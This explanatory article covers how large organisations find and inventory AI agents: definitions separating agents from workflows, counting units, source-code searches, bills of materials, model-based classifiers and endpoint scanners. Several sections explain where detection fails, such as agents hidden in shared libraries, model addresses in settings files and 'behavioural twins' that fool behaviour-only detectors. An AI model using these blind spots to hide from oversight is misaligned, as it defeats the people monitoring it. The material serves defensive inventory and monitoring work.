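# Finding the AI agents inside a large organisation and telling them apart from ordinary software

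## What counts as an agent, and what is being counted

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, other programs carry them out, and the model receives the results before choosing again. A language model by itself only produces text, but inside an agent that text can direct other programs to change a customer's address, delete a file or issue a refund. Software engineers use agents to write and test code, support departments use them to answer customers, and office staff build small ones for chores such as compiling a weekly digest.

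A large company also runs many thousands of programs that contain no model, such as scheduled scripts, installers, backup jobs and mail-sorting rules. Its security staff want to know which programs are agents, who runs them and what they can reach. This is hard to establish from the outside because an agent and an ordinary automation script can start the same processes and open the same kind of encrypted connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls the ordinary program in such a pair the agent's behavioural twin. Employees also adopt AI tools without approval, a practice called shadow AI, so a list of approved software can omit much of what actually runs. Before a company can count its agents, it has to decide which programs qualify and what makes one agent rather than two.

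### The agent loop

The mechanism is short. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation that the maker of the Claude models writes for developers, treats it as a contract between an application and a model. It runs as follows:

1. The application sends the model a goal, together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a statement of the inputs it accepts.
2. The model replies either with a final answer or with a structured request to use a tool, such as a request to look up order 4417.
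3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from the model's reply until that reply contains no further tool request, or until the application reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

The model only requests actions and ordinary code carries them out, so a company can make that code refuse a request, cap the size of a refund or wait for a person's approval. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. One of its tools is a command shell, the text interface developers use to start programs and handle files. The agent appends each command's output to the earlier text and queries the model again. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final reply.

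### Three programs for one email

The difference between an agent and its neighbours is easiest to see in programs that do the same job. Here are three ways to handle an email to a shop, in simplified form:

```
KEYWORD SCRIPT
if the email contains "refund": move it to the refunds queue
otherwise: move it to the general queue

LABELLING WORKFLOW
label = model(email, "Answer refund, delivery or other")
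if label is "refund": move it to the refunds queue
if label is "delivery": look up the parcel, send the standard reply
otherwise: move it to the general queue

EMAIL AGENT
history = goal + email + list of tools
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply requests no tool: stop
    result = run the requested tool
    add reply and result to history
```

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that the shop sent the replacement to her old address. The keyword script doesn't find the word "refund", so it moves the message to the general queue. In the labelling workflow, the model returns "delivery", and the program looks up the parcel and sends a standard reply saying that the courier delivered it, which doesn't help her. The email agent might request her list of orders, find two, request the delivery address on the second, request a change of address and a new shipment,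 and then write to her. Another email would lead to a different sequence of steps, and nobody can work out the sequence from the code alone because it contains only the loop and the tools.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools run through "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The keyword script has no model, so it is neither. The labelling workflow almost exactly matches one of the guide's examples, in which a model sorts customer queries into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and a separate process then handles each type. The email agent is an agent by this definition, and the guide lists customer support, with access to order histories and the power to issue refunds, as one of two promising uses.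 The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the clarity in his note on the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, and complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume that everybody else shares their definition. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the same distinction.

Canale and Soulis wrote their definition for people who have to find agents on company laptops. They define an agent as software that calls a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, the file system, a browser or a network service. The email agent meets this definition and the keyword script does not. The labelling workflow doesn't meet it either, because Canale and Soulis describe a loop that returns the results of actions to the model, and here the model produces one word and doesn't receive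 the result. Without that requirement, the workflow would qualify if it ran every minute to process new mail, since it calls a model and the model's label leads to an action. A company that copies the three conditions into a policy but omits the return of results will therefore list every mail sorter that calls a model.

The two definitions agree on these three programs but disagree about a pattern that the Anthropic guide calls orchestrator-workers. In the kettle example, a central model would read the complaint and write its own list of checks (the order, the warehouse record, the courier's log). The program would hand each check to a further model call that queries the right system, the central model would combine the findings, and the program would update the ticket. Anthropic classes this pattern as a workflow, although its guide says that the central model determines the subtasks. Under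 the three conditions of Canale and Soulis, the program is most naturally an agent, because it reaches a model, works through a list that the model wrote, uses tools that touch company systems, and returns the findings to the model. It is reasonable to classify the program by what can happen after the findings come back. If the central model can then order a further check, it is choosing actions based on results, and the program is an agent. If the program allows only one pass, a person has fixed the sequence in advance, and "fixed workflow" is the better name.

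The opposite disagreement arises when the loop runs on a supplier's servers. Anthropic runs some tools itself, including web search and code execution. A company's program sends one request and gets one answer, but in between the model may have searched, read the results and searched again several times. This looks like an agent under Anthropic's distinction, because the model directed its own tool use. But the company's program contains no loop and owns no tools, so it does not qualify on a strict reading of Canale and Soulis. I don't expect one answer to suit every company. A company worried about where its data goes has good reason to list such a program, while one worried about changes to its customer records could leave it out.

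Some software is connected with agents without being one. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that Anthropic released in November 2024 to let one agent connect to many systems. Model Context Protocol's *Server concepts* says typical servers give access to files, databases, code on GitHub, messages in Slack or a calendar. A server does nothing until an agent (or some other client) calls it. In their tests, Canale and Soulis therefore count an MCP server that runs alone as an "AI component", along with a process that only loads a model and a script that queries a model but has no tools. A security team may well want to list all of these, but it should not count them as agents.

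### Coding agents, computer-use agents and low-code agents

A coding agent reads, writes and runs code. Software companies build the well-known ones, such as Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Developers install them on their laptops, where the agents act with the developer's privileges. If the developer can read the source code of the payments system, so can the agent. Some coding agents run elsewhere. Canale and Soulis give the example of GitHub's cloud agent, which edits and tests code on a remote machine and leaves no trace on the laptop.

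A computer-use agent runs the usual agent loop, but works through a screen. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, the application sends the model a task, receives a list of actions such as clicks and keystrokes, performs them in order and returns a screenshot of the new screen. This repeats until the model requests no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* offers 17 such operations, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming. The model supplier provides the trained model and the format of the requests, and a company's developers usually supply the application that carries them out. The agent can run in an employee's own browser or on a desktop computer, and OpenAI also offers a browser on its own servers.

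People build low-code agents from menus, connectors and written instructions. Microsoft describes Copilot Studio as a managed service in which customers build agents through a graphical interface while Microsoft runs the infrastructure. The builders are IT developers and other people in the business who, Microsoft says, do not need to code. A related feature lets office workers create automations by describing them in a chat. Such an agent may have no source file in the company's repositories and no program on anyone's laptop.

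These kinds overlap. The software kit described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets a company embed Claude Code's loop in its own applications, and most installations of the kit include the Claude Code program. A finance team could use the kit to check invoices, and a search for coding agents might then report the invoice checker, which runs Claude Code's loop but isn't used for coding. The kinds also leave out the home-made agent, a script of perhaps a few dozen lines that runs an agent loop but has no product name, installer or signature. The email agent above could be one.

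Where an agent runs also doesn't determine who controls it. *What AI Agents Are and How to Classify What's on Your Estate*, a guide by Hartmann from the security vendor Mondoo, compares a coding agent deployed by the IT department with the same agent installed by an employee on their own. Both run in the same place, but the company sets the configuration and keeps a record of what the agent does only when IT deploys it.

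### Code that makes an agent, and code that an agent makes

Agentic code is code that implements or configures an agent. The last of the three email programs is an example, whether or not a person typed it. Code that an agent wrote is a separate category, and most of it may be ordinary software. Bolin notes that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. If Codex writes a script that converts dates in a payroll file, the script contains no model or agent loop, and it will keep working after Codex is removed.

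Software written by an agent can itself be an agent, as when a coding agent writes an email agent. Canale and Soulis give this case a good deal of attention because an agent's products can then make further products with no person involved. But whether a coding agent's output is itself an agent has to be checked file by file. A repository full of contributions from Claude Code shows that somebody used a coding agent there, but not that the software in it is an agent. An agent that an engineer wrote by hand in 2024 will have no such contributions to identify it.

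### One agent, or 500, or 600

Suppose a company's engineers write one agent definition, meaning one set of code, instructions and tools. Five hundred employees use it on 600 laptops, because 100 of them have a second laptop. Each laptop starts the agent four times a day. How many agents does the company have?

| Unit | Count | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1 | Finding the person who answers for the design and purpose |
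| User | 500 | Knowing whose permissions the agent acts with |
| Machine | 600 | Sending out a correction or a block |
| Run | 2,400 a day | Reconstructing what happened, and what it cost |

None of these is wrong, but a company that reports 600 agents is not necessarily more exposed than one that reports a single agent. Totals from surveys and product dashboards cannot be compared with each other if they are given without a unit, nor can gaps between the numbers of approved and discovered agents.

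Microsoft Defender, which is security software for company computers, counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. In Microsoft's example, one person who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device appears once. The laptops above would give 600 entries, and a shared laptop on which two people run the agent would give two. Canale and Soulis report one finding per tool and user on each machine they scan, and they regard Microsoft's unit as the same as theirs.

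This unit is sensible for a laptop, but it hides some details. Canale and Soulis note that many coding agents also read settings from inside a project, including which MCP servers are available there. The 15 folders behind a single entry could therefore hold 15 different sets of tools, and one set might include a connection to a customer database. The unit also has no obvious meaning for a low-code agent on a supplier's servers, where there is no employee device to count. Microsoft shows cloud agents and local agents in one inventory. If a shared cloud agent takes up one row there and a coding agent takes up 600, the length of the list is not very informative. Companies would do better to record the definition and its installations separately and link the two, which requires one extra field.

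### What the list is for

An inventory is a list of an organisation's agents that records at least the owner, purpose and access of each one. The owner matters most because that person has to answer most other questions, such as whether the agent still needs its access to the refunds system, whether an odd action was intended, or whether anyone would miss the agent if it were removed. In Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, an agent's entry includes its name and version, its device and user, when it was first seen and last updated, its auto-approve status (whether actions can go ahead without a person's consent) and any MCP servers found in its configuration. A scanner can collect all of these details, but it cannot determine why the agent exists, and the user on whose laptop it runs may not be the person responsible for it.

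An organisation needs a list of its agents to limit their access and monitor them, because it cannot narrow the permissions of a program it has not found, or tell that program's normal activity from a fault. Responders can also start from the list in an incident. If a supplier reports a flaw in one agent, they need to know the same day which machines have it. Microsoft (2026) offers some customers a version of this for OpenClaw, an agent that can run continuously on a user's machine. Administrators can see which Windows devices run it and block the common ways it starts.

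Retirement gets less attention than it deserves. Canale and Soulis model the stock of unapproved scripts, automations and tools that agents leave behind in a company, month by month:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Here X is the stock and A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, each of whom adds ρ new items a month through the agent. Each month, the company retires or people abandon a share δ of the stock. A share φ of the stock is itself agentic, and each agentic item creates σ further items a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the stock grows exponentially. In their illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. If δ is 0.05, the stock eventually grows by about 5 per cent a month; if δ is 0.15, it levels off at ten items for each of these employees.

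Canale and Soulis make clear that the numbers are invented for illustration, and they know of no measurement of σ. I would put no weight on the exponential. The more modest point does not depend on it. Some items disappear because people abandon them, but a company can deliberately retire only what it has found.

### Precision and recall

Two figures describe how well a search for agents works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are agents, and recall is the share of all agents that the search flagged. If a department has 2,000 installed programs, including 40 agents, and a scanner flags 50 programs, of which 30 are agents, its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. Its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. The scanner misses ten agents, and 20 employees get a needless query about an ordinary program.

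Precision is easier to measure than recall, because somebody can check the 50 flagged programs. Recall requires the true total of 40, which a company does not know when it begins to look. Testers therefore place known agents on a machine and count how many the scanner finds, but the test may not resemble conditions in the company.

Both figures also depend on what is counted as one agent. Suppose the 30 agents the scanner found are installations of one popular coding agent, and the ten it missed are ten different home-made scripts. Recall is 75 per cent if each installation counts as an agent. If each distinct agent definition counts once, there are eleven agents and the scanner found one, so recall is 9 per cent.

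## What a program's source code can reveal

An agent's call to a model, its set of tools and the loop that returns the results must all exist somewhere as code. A company that keeps its software in repositories can search for these parts centrally, without installing a scanner on anyone's laptop. It can also examine a program that runs only once a quarter, which a scan of running processes would probably miss. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, implies that no such search can be perfect, but practical obstacles matter more.

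### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as printing a negative number at some point. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a file contains the word "import", which can be checked with a simple text search.

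Whether a program is an agent depends on its behaviour, and no procedure can determine this from source code for every program. For any program P that contains no model, we can write a new program that runs P and then starts the email agent from the previous section. The new program acts as an agent if P finishes, but not if P runs for ever, because then the email agent never starts. A perfect agent detector could therefore be used to determine whether any such P finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do.

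A company can use a detector that is right about most of the programs people actually write, rather than every possible program, or one that returns "unknown" in difficult cases. It can also accept errors in one direction. For example, a search that finds the email agent's loop in the text will flag the new program whether or not P finishes, which is sensible for an inventory.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses Python code without running it. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web or hand over to a second agent, which can send email. Because the model chooses the steps, AgentFlow records every step that the program permits. This over-approximation leads to some false positives, because a program may permit a step that it never takes.

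### What is missing from the code

An agent may get its tools only when it runs. The email tool in the AgentFlow example sits on an MCP server, and the code contains little more than a label, an address and a rule that a person must approve each use. Whoever operates the server can change what the tool does without changing the company's repository.

Prompts and settings files can matter as much as the code. If a program reads its maximum number of steps from a file, changing that number from one to 20 turns a fixed workflow into an agent, because the model can then see the results of its actions. The model's address may also be set outside the program. Canale and Soulis point out that most agents and developer kits let a user redirect model calls with a single environment variable.

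Internal libraries can hide an agent's loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Bisheng, an open-source project. To a developer who uses it, one of Bisheng's functions looks like an ordinary model call, with one question and one answer. Inside, the function calls the model, and if the model requests a web search, it adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again.

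A company usually doesn't have the source code of software it buys. A supplier can add an agent to its helpdesk product in an update without any change to the buyer's repositories. Wang and colleagues exclude low-code agents and finished products such as Claude Code from their analysis. Even a very good code search therefore covers only the software a company writes for itself.

### A search in layers

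A search of that software can start with cheap text matching and move on to analysis that follows values through the code:

1. Search dependency lists and import statements for agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI.
2. Search for calls to a model, through a supplier's library or a known web address.
3. Look for tool definitions that the program passes to the model.
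4. Look for a loop that returns the results of tools to the model.
5. Follow the model's output to see whether it reaches an action, such as a shell command, a database write or a payment.

Here are three simplified programs that process employees' expense claims:

```
FIXED WORKFLOW
import model_kit
for each claim in todays_claims:
    summary = model_kit.ask("Summarise: " + claim.text)
    database.save(claim.id, summary)

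OBVIOUS AGENT
import agent_framework
clerk = Agent(instructions = "Settle this claim",
              tools = [look_up_policy, email_employee, pay_claim])
for each claim in todays_claims:
    run(clerk, claim)

HIDDEN AGENT
import company_helpers
for each claim in todays_claims:
    company_helpers.complete("settle", claim)

company_helpers, in another repository:
    complete(task, item):
        history = read_prompt(task) + item
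        actions = read_settings(task)
        repeat:
            reply = send(settings.address, history, actions)
            if reply requests no action: return reply
            result = actions[reply.action](reply.details)
            add reply and result to history
```

The settings file for "settle" lists the same three actions that the obvious agent has, so the two agents can do the same things. The layers give very different results for them:

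| Layer | Fixed workflow | Obvious agent | Hidden agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework imports | No match | Match | No match |
| Model calls | Match | Match, if the search knows what `run` does | No match, because the address is in a settings file |
| Tool definitions | No match | Match, with all three tools | The library passes a list, but its contents are in the settings file |
| Loop that returns results | No match | Match, if the search knows what `run` does | Match, in the library only |
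| Data flow to an action | Match, because the summary reaches the database | Match, because the model can request a payment | Uncertain, because the reply selects the function |

### Imports and model calls

Searching source code for imports of agent frameworks is a quick and easy way to find the obvious agents, and researchers often use it to collect agents for study. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects that import any of five frameworks, removed copies and archived projects, and then removed projects without a recognisable framework construct, such as code that creates an agent or a tool. This last filter is needed because a program can import LangChain just to call a model once. The filters left 5,399 projects, of which 3,823 used LangChain or LangGraph.

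Searching source code for imports of agent frameworks can miss agents. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read roughly four million lines of source code from eleven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. None of the eleven imports a general-purpose agent framework in its running code, so an import search would have missed them all. A company can recognise those products by name, but home-made agents are harder to spot. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven, has about 100 lines, and Barbaste and colleagues offer readers a 90-line starting point to copy. An engineer can build a working agent from something similar, and an import search will miss it. A search for model calls could still find Mini-SWE-Agent, because it calls its model through LiteLLM, a library for reaching many suppliers.

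Searching for the word "agent" is unreliable because it also matches system and monitoring agents. To exclude these, *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) also required "AI", "LLM" or "assistant" in a project's name or description. An insurer would get even more false matches, because its code is full of references to human agents. Lists of framework names also go out of date. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) warns that hand-written matching rules can quickly become obsolete, and Wang and colleagues had to describe 143 constructs to cover their five frameworks.

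Model calls are a broader net. Canale and Soulis cite a count of more than 1.1 million public repositories that use a developer kit for language models, and many of those programs may do no more than summarise or label text, like the fixed workflow above. The search still misses the hidden agent, whose code contains no supplier's name or address. (A model gateway, a company-run service through which all model calls are meant to pass, would record the call whatever the code looks like.)

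### Tools, loops and data flow

A list of tools passed to a model is better evidence of an agent, and the inventory can also use it to record what the agent can access. In real code, the agent, its tools and their approval rules are often defined far apart. AgentFlow traces each name in an agent's tool list back to its definition, so it can connect an agent to an email tool and to the approval rule on that tool. A common false lead is a tool that developers define only to make the model answer in a fixed format, and that the program never runs.

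The agent loop distinguishes an agent from a workflow, but a crude search for loops is misleading. The fixed workflow calls a model inside a loop that visits each claim in turn and never passes a summary back to the model. The obvious agent has the same loop over claims, but its agent loop is inside the framework's `run` function, where a search of the company's own code won't find it. To detect that loop, the search needs a description of what `run` does.

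Hou and colleagues measured how much such descriptions help in finding agent loops with no effective limit on repetition, which is a narrower task than finding agents in general. Their tool, IAL-Scan, turns a project into a graph of model calls, tool calls and stored messages, looks for cycles, and checks whether a limit applies to each one. Across 6,549 Python agent projects, it found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 then examined the code around each candidate and helped discard those with a firm limit or no agent in the loop. That left 74, of which human reviewers confirmed 68. The GPT-5.5 stage raised precision from 20 to 92 per cent without losing any of the 68. Without the descriptions of framework behaviour, the tool reported 276 loops, of which only 61 were real.

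IAL-Scan also found the loop inside the Bisheng function, so static analysis can detect loops inside at least some wrappers. But every project in the sample already showed signs of containing an agent, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms a similar search would raise among ordinary programs such as payroll scripts and backup jobs.

Data-flow analysis marks the model's output and follows it through assignments and function calls. It flags the fixed workflow because the summary ends up in a database, even though the model's output doesn't determine what the program does next. In the hidden agent, the model's reply selects which function runs, so an analysis that can't read the settings file must either assume that any function might run or stop tracing the output.

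AgentFlow offers the most informative test of this layer. Wang and colleagues used it to search the 5,399 projects for agents in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, and it reported such paths in 238 projects. They checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 errors, the path was real but the action was fairly harmless, such as reading a local file or running a restricted calculator. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes included custom wrappers and tools attached at run time, the same features that hide the agent in the example above.

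Recall depends on how many unreported agents there are, so nine misses in 100 unreported agents doesn't mean that recall is 91 per cent. If there were ten unreported agents for every report, each 100 reports would contain 73 real risks, and the 1,000 unreported agents would contain about 90 more. Recall would then be about 45 per cent.

Companies often already have general code scanners, but these have few rules for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established scanners found only 14 to 25 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of agent code. *Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner built for agents, found 40 of 42 known flaws in 22 samples, with six false alarms. Both tests were for flaws in programs already known to be agents, so neither measures whether a scanner can find an agent among ordinary software.

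Running the fast layers on everything and the slow ones only on what they flag would miss the hidden agent, which matches neither the import search nor the search for model calls. But AgentFlow needs 14 seconds for a median project, so running it on 100,000 projects would take one process at least 16 days. I would start with the company's shared libraries. There are far fewer of them, and once somebody establishes that `company_helpers.complete` contains an agent loop, a plain text search will find every program that calls it.

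None of these methods looks for signs that a coding agent worked on the code, such as the commit messages and configuration files that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched for.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and some recent software also tries to add agents, prompts and tools. In principle, a company could generate one for each repository and get much of its inventory from the results.

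Many of these documents are meant to describe a model or project, not to identify agents. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined a generator that starts from the name of a model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and collects the model's licence, documentation and configuration. *AIGen* (2026) produced 124 entries for eight machine-learning projects, and its evaluators rated 91 per cent of the entries perfect or good. Those ratings measure how well the tool describes a project, not whether it can recognise an agent.

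Wang and colleagues ran three existing tools and AgentFlow on 100 projects from their collection:

| Tool | Components listed | Agents listed | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera | 3,615 | 0 | 100 |
| Drako | 971 | 141 | 100 |
| Cisco | 141 | 17 | 100 |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 98 |

The tool with the longest list found no agents, and most of its entries were packages, models and similar items. The table gives only counts, though, and a count can be high because a tool is thorough or because it lists things that aren't there. The comparison also favours AgentFlow, because Wang and colleagues developed it and all 100 projects use frameworks that it supports. Still, Cisco's tool listed only 17 agents, so it listed none in at least 83 of the projects. Most of the 100 projects probably contain an agent, given how Wang and colleagues chose them, so the tool probably missed agents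 in many of them.

Nobody seems to have published independent figures for the precision or recall of the three other tools. A company that buys one has only the supplier's claims to rely on, so it would be wise to test the tool first on a few dozen repositories whose contents it already knows.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can read a repository and judge whether it contains an agent, which avoids the need for a rule for every framework. Few tests of this exact task exist. Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) report the best available one in *AgentBug-Smith*, for which they needed agent projects whose bugs they could study. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, a written definition and a set of yes-or-no questions about whether the project depends on a model supplier's kit, keeps prompt templates and has an agent loop. Two people then checked a random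 132 of the 225 bug reports that came through the selection, along with the repositories behind them. The model was right about the repository in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for a plain request without the definition and questions.

The improvement is large, and a definition takes little effort to write. But the checkers only looked at items that the selection had accepted, so the 95 per cent figure measures precision, and recall is unknown. The definition is also looser than the one in the previous section, because a repository needs only "some" of the listed components to qualify. A labelling workflow that uses a supplier's kit, keeps its prompts in a folder and mentions a language model in its documentation would get three yes answers.

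People also find this judgement hard. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 47 repositories as agentic or not. Their first-round agreement was 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all items belong in one category, and 40 of the 47 repositories eventually qualified, so the annotators may have agreed more often than the figure suggests. The two checkers who worked with Cheng and colleagues reached 0.88. The tasks were different, but labels are a poor test of any classifier if the people who made them had not first agreed on a definition.

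A more expensive option is to let the model explore the repository itself. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), models that explored repositories with shell commands were about as accurate on four classification tasks as models given prepared extracts. A model with access to both repositories in the expenses example could open `company_helpers` and read the loop. Hou and colleagues tried something similar, asking Codex to find unlimited loops in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had raised a candidate. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases, timed out or failed on 75 projects, and used about 34 times as many tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for) as IAL-Scan. A plain model that read the files one at a time found 23 cases, although it saw only part of the code. For now, exploration looks better suited to a few hundred doubtful repositories than to all of a company's repositories.

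All these studies drew on projects that are easy to recognise as agents. Cheng and colleagues started from public lists of agent projects, and Wang and colleagues started from framework imports. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found its 157 projects using search terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", with help from curated lists. A script called `month_end_v3` in an accounts department's folder would not have appeared in any of these samples. Recall in a real company is therefore probably lower than these studies suggest.

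### When agents are rare

Precision also falls in a real company, because most of its programs aren't agents. Suppose a company has 100,000 programs, of which 1,000 are agents. On generous assumptions, its search finds 90 per cent of the agents (its recall) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the ordinary programs (its false-positive rate). The search then flags 900 agents and 1,980 of the 99,000 other programs. Only 900 of the 2,880 flagged programs are agents, a precision of about 31 per cent.

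In general, if p is the share of programs that are agents, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate:

precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

If half of the programs were agents, the same search would have a precision of 98 per cent. Cheng and colleagues measured their 95 per cent on projects picked largely because they looked like agents, which is why that figure doesn't carry over to all of a company's code. To reach 90 per cent precision in the example, the search could raise at most 100 false alarms, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

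Improving the search that much would be hard. It is easier to ask the repository's owner, and most repositories have one who knows what the program does. People disagree about what "agent" means, so the question should be about facts, such as "Does this program send the results of its actions back to a language model, which can then request another action?" An owner can answer in about two minutes, whereas a security engineer who has never seen the code might need half an hour.

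Suppose that owners answer yes for 95 per cent of the agents and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of the other programs. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated to those of the search. The workload then changes as follows:

| Method | Owners' time | Programs for an engineer to review | Agents among them | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | None | 2,880 | 900 | 1,440 hours |
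| Search, then ask owners of flagged programs | 96 hours | 954 | 855 | 477 hours |
| Ask all owners, no search | 3,333 hours | 5,900 | 950 | 2,950 hours |

Adding the question raises precision to 90 per cent and cuts the total time from 1,440 hours to 573. The time saved may be greater in practice, because one owner often has several flagged programs and can answer for all of them at once. Asking everybody, without searching first, finds the most agents, but it takes more than ten times as long and most of the yes answers are wrong.

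Asking owners also misses 45 agents whose owners answer no, and it can't recover the 100 that the search never flagged. The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is also doubtful. An engineer who calls `company_helpers.complete` may believe that it is an ordinary model call, and will answer no for the same reason that the call was hard to classify in the search. Questions about a shared library should therefore go to the people who maintain it.

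## Controlled tests of detection on company computers

A search of the company's repositories will miss a script that an accountant keeps only on her laptop, but a scanner on the laptop might find it. While the script runs, Windows tracks its process, the other processes it starts and the remote addresses it connects to. A scanner can read all of this without the source code.

Several vendors sell scanners that look for AI agents on company computers, but public tests are scarce. Canale and Soulis wrote an open-source scanner for Windows, Agent Detector, and compared it with three simpler detectors on the same agents and ordinary programs. They know of no earlier academic work that makes this comparison. They also argue that a scanner can't find agents reliably just by looking for programs that behave like agents.

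### The behavioural-twin argument

Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, such as a word processor injecting code into another program. The same approach looks promising for home-made agents, which have no product name to search for. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages, and a scanner can observe both.

Canale and Soulis divide everything that a scanner can observe about a running program p into behaviour, β, and identity, ι:

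x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Identity is the set of strings that name software or a service, such as a product name, a publisher's signature, a web address or the value of a setting. Behaviour is everything else, including which process started which, what files they touch, and the number, timing and volume of their connections. The names of generic components such as `python.exe` count as behaviour because they show what kind of process is running but not which product. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour, β(a) = β(b), but different identities, ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

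Now take a detector that uses only behaviour. Its verdict is some function f of β, so for an agent a and its twin b:

f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

The detector receives the same input from both programs, so it either flags both and raises a false alarm on the twin, or flags neither and misses the agent. More training data or a different threshold won't help it tell them apart.

A pair of twins is easy to construct. Suppose a script contacts a model every five seconds and sends a command to a shell each time. If somebody replaces the model's address with that of a package index, a public catalogue of software libraries, the script becomes ordinary automation with the same processes and pattern of connections.

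Canale and Soulis describe their result as trivial, and its practical importance depends on how common twins are. Exact twins may be rare, but many programs on a developer's laptop come close. The command `npm install`, which adds JavaScript libraries to a project, downloads them over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell. A code editor keeps connections open while its built-in terminal runs commands. An administrator's script may query a Microsoft service and then run commands. A detector that ignores names has to be stricter to avoid flagging these programs, and then it misses more agents.

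Canale and Soulis point out that the argument is limited because real agents and real automation may differ in timing and volume. Models usually stream their answers piece by piece, which gives the traffic a distinctive shape, and an agent tends to run its next command just after an answer ends. These features count as behaviour, so two programs that differ in them aren't twins, and a detector that measured these features might tell the programs apart. Canale and Soulis leave building such a detector and testing it on real agents and real automation to future work. The rules they tested are much simpler and use only information about processes and whether a connection exists.

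Identity alone isn't enough to show that a program is an agent either. A connection to a model supplier shows that a program uses a model, but a chat program that can't act on anything has the same connection. Canale and Soulis therefore combine the two kinds of evidence.

### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the traces that an agent can leave on a computer into six layers. They scanned a laptop that had Claude Code installed and also ran a short Python script that imitates a home-made agent:

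| Layer | Examples of evidence | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, install path, publisher's signature | `claude.exe` in its usual folder | Only `python.exe` |
| Running processes | Command lines, parent and child processes | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
| Network | Open connections and the services they reach | Anthropic's model service | Anthropic's model service |
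| Installation | Installed programs, packages, editor extensions | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP servers, model addresses | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Windows' record of past programs, dates of history folders | Recent project activity | None |

The home-made agent appears in only two layers, process and network, because nobody installed it and it has no name, settings folder or history of its own. It would also appear in the configuration layer if its developer had put the model's address in an environment variable. The process and network evidence disappears when the script stops, leaving at most a Windows record that Python ran, which doesn't help on a laptop where Python runs every day.

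Well-known products are much easier to find. On one researcher's workstation, Agent Detector and a separate inventory script agreed about all nine tools on the list. Three were running, two were installed, three had left folders behind after removal, and one was absent. The script reads the same kinds of sources as Agent Detector, so both would have missed any tool that neither recognised. An earlier version of the detector had reported traces of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. That agent wasn't on the machine, but a different Copilot product had started to use its settings folder.

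With administrator rights, the scanner also found two background services, one for Claude Desktop and one for the Codex application. Both run even if nobody uses the application, so a count of running agents can be higher than the number of people who use one.

### The rule that joins a connection to a shell

Agent Detector recognises 39 tools by their names, folders and other fixed traces. For agents that aren't on the list, it relies mainly on a rule that joins network evidence to process evidence:

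1. List the open connections. For each one, Windows records the process that owns it and the numerical address at the other end.
2. Work out which service each address belongs to, using a catalogue of 184 entries that covers model suppliers, resellers and similar services.
3. If the service is in the catalogue and the process isn't a web browser, mark the process as connected to a model.
4. Check whether a marked process has started a shell or another interpreter, either directly or through a process that it started.
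5. If it has, report a probable agent.

The twin fails at the third step. The package index isn't in the catalogue, so the scanner never considers the twin's shell.

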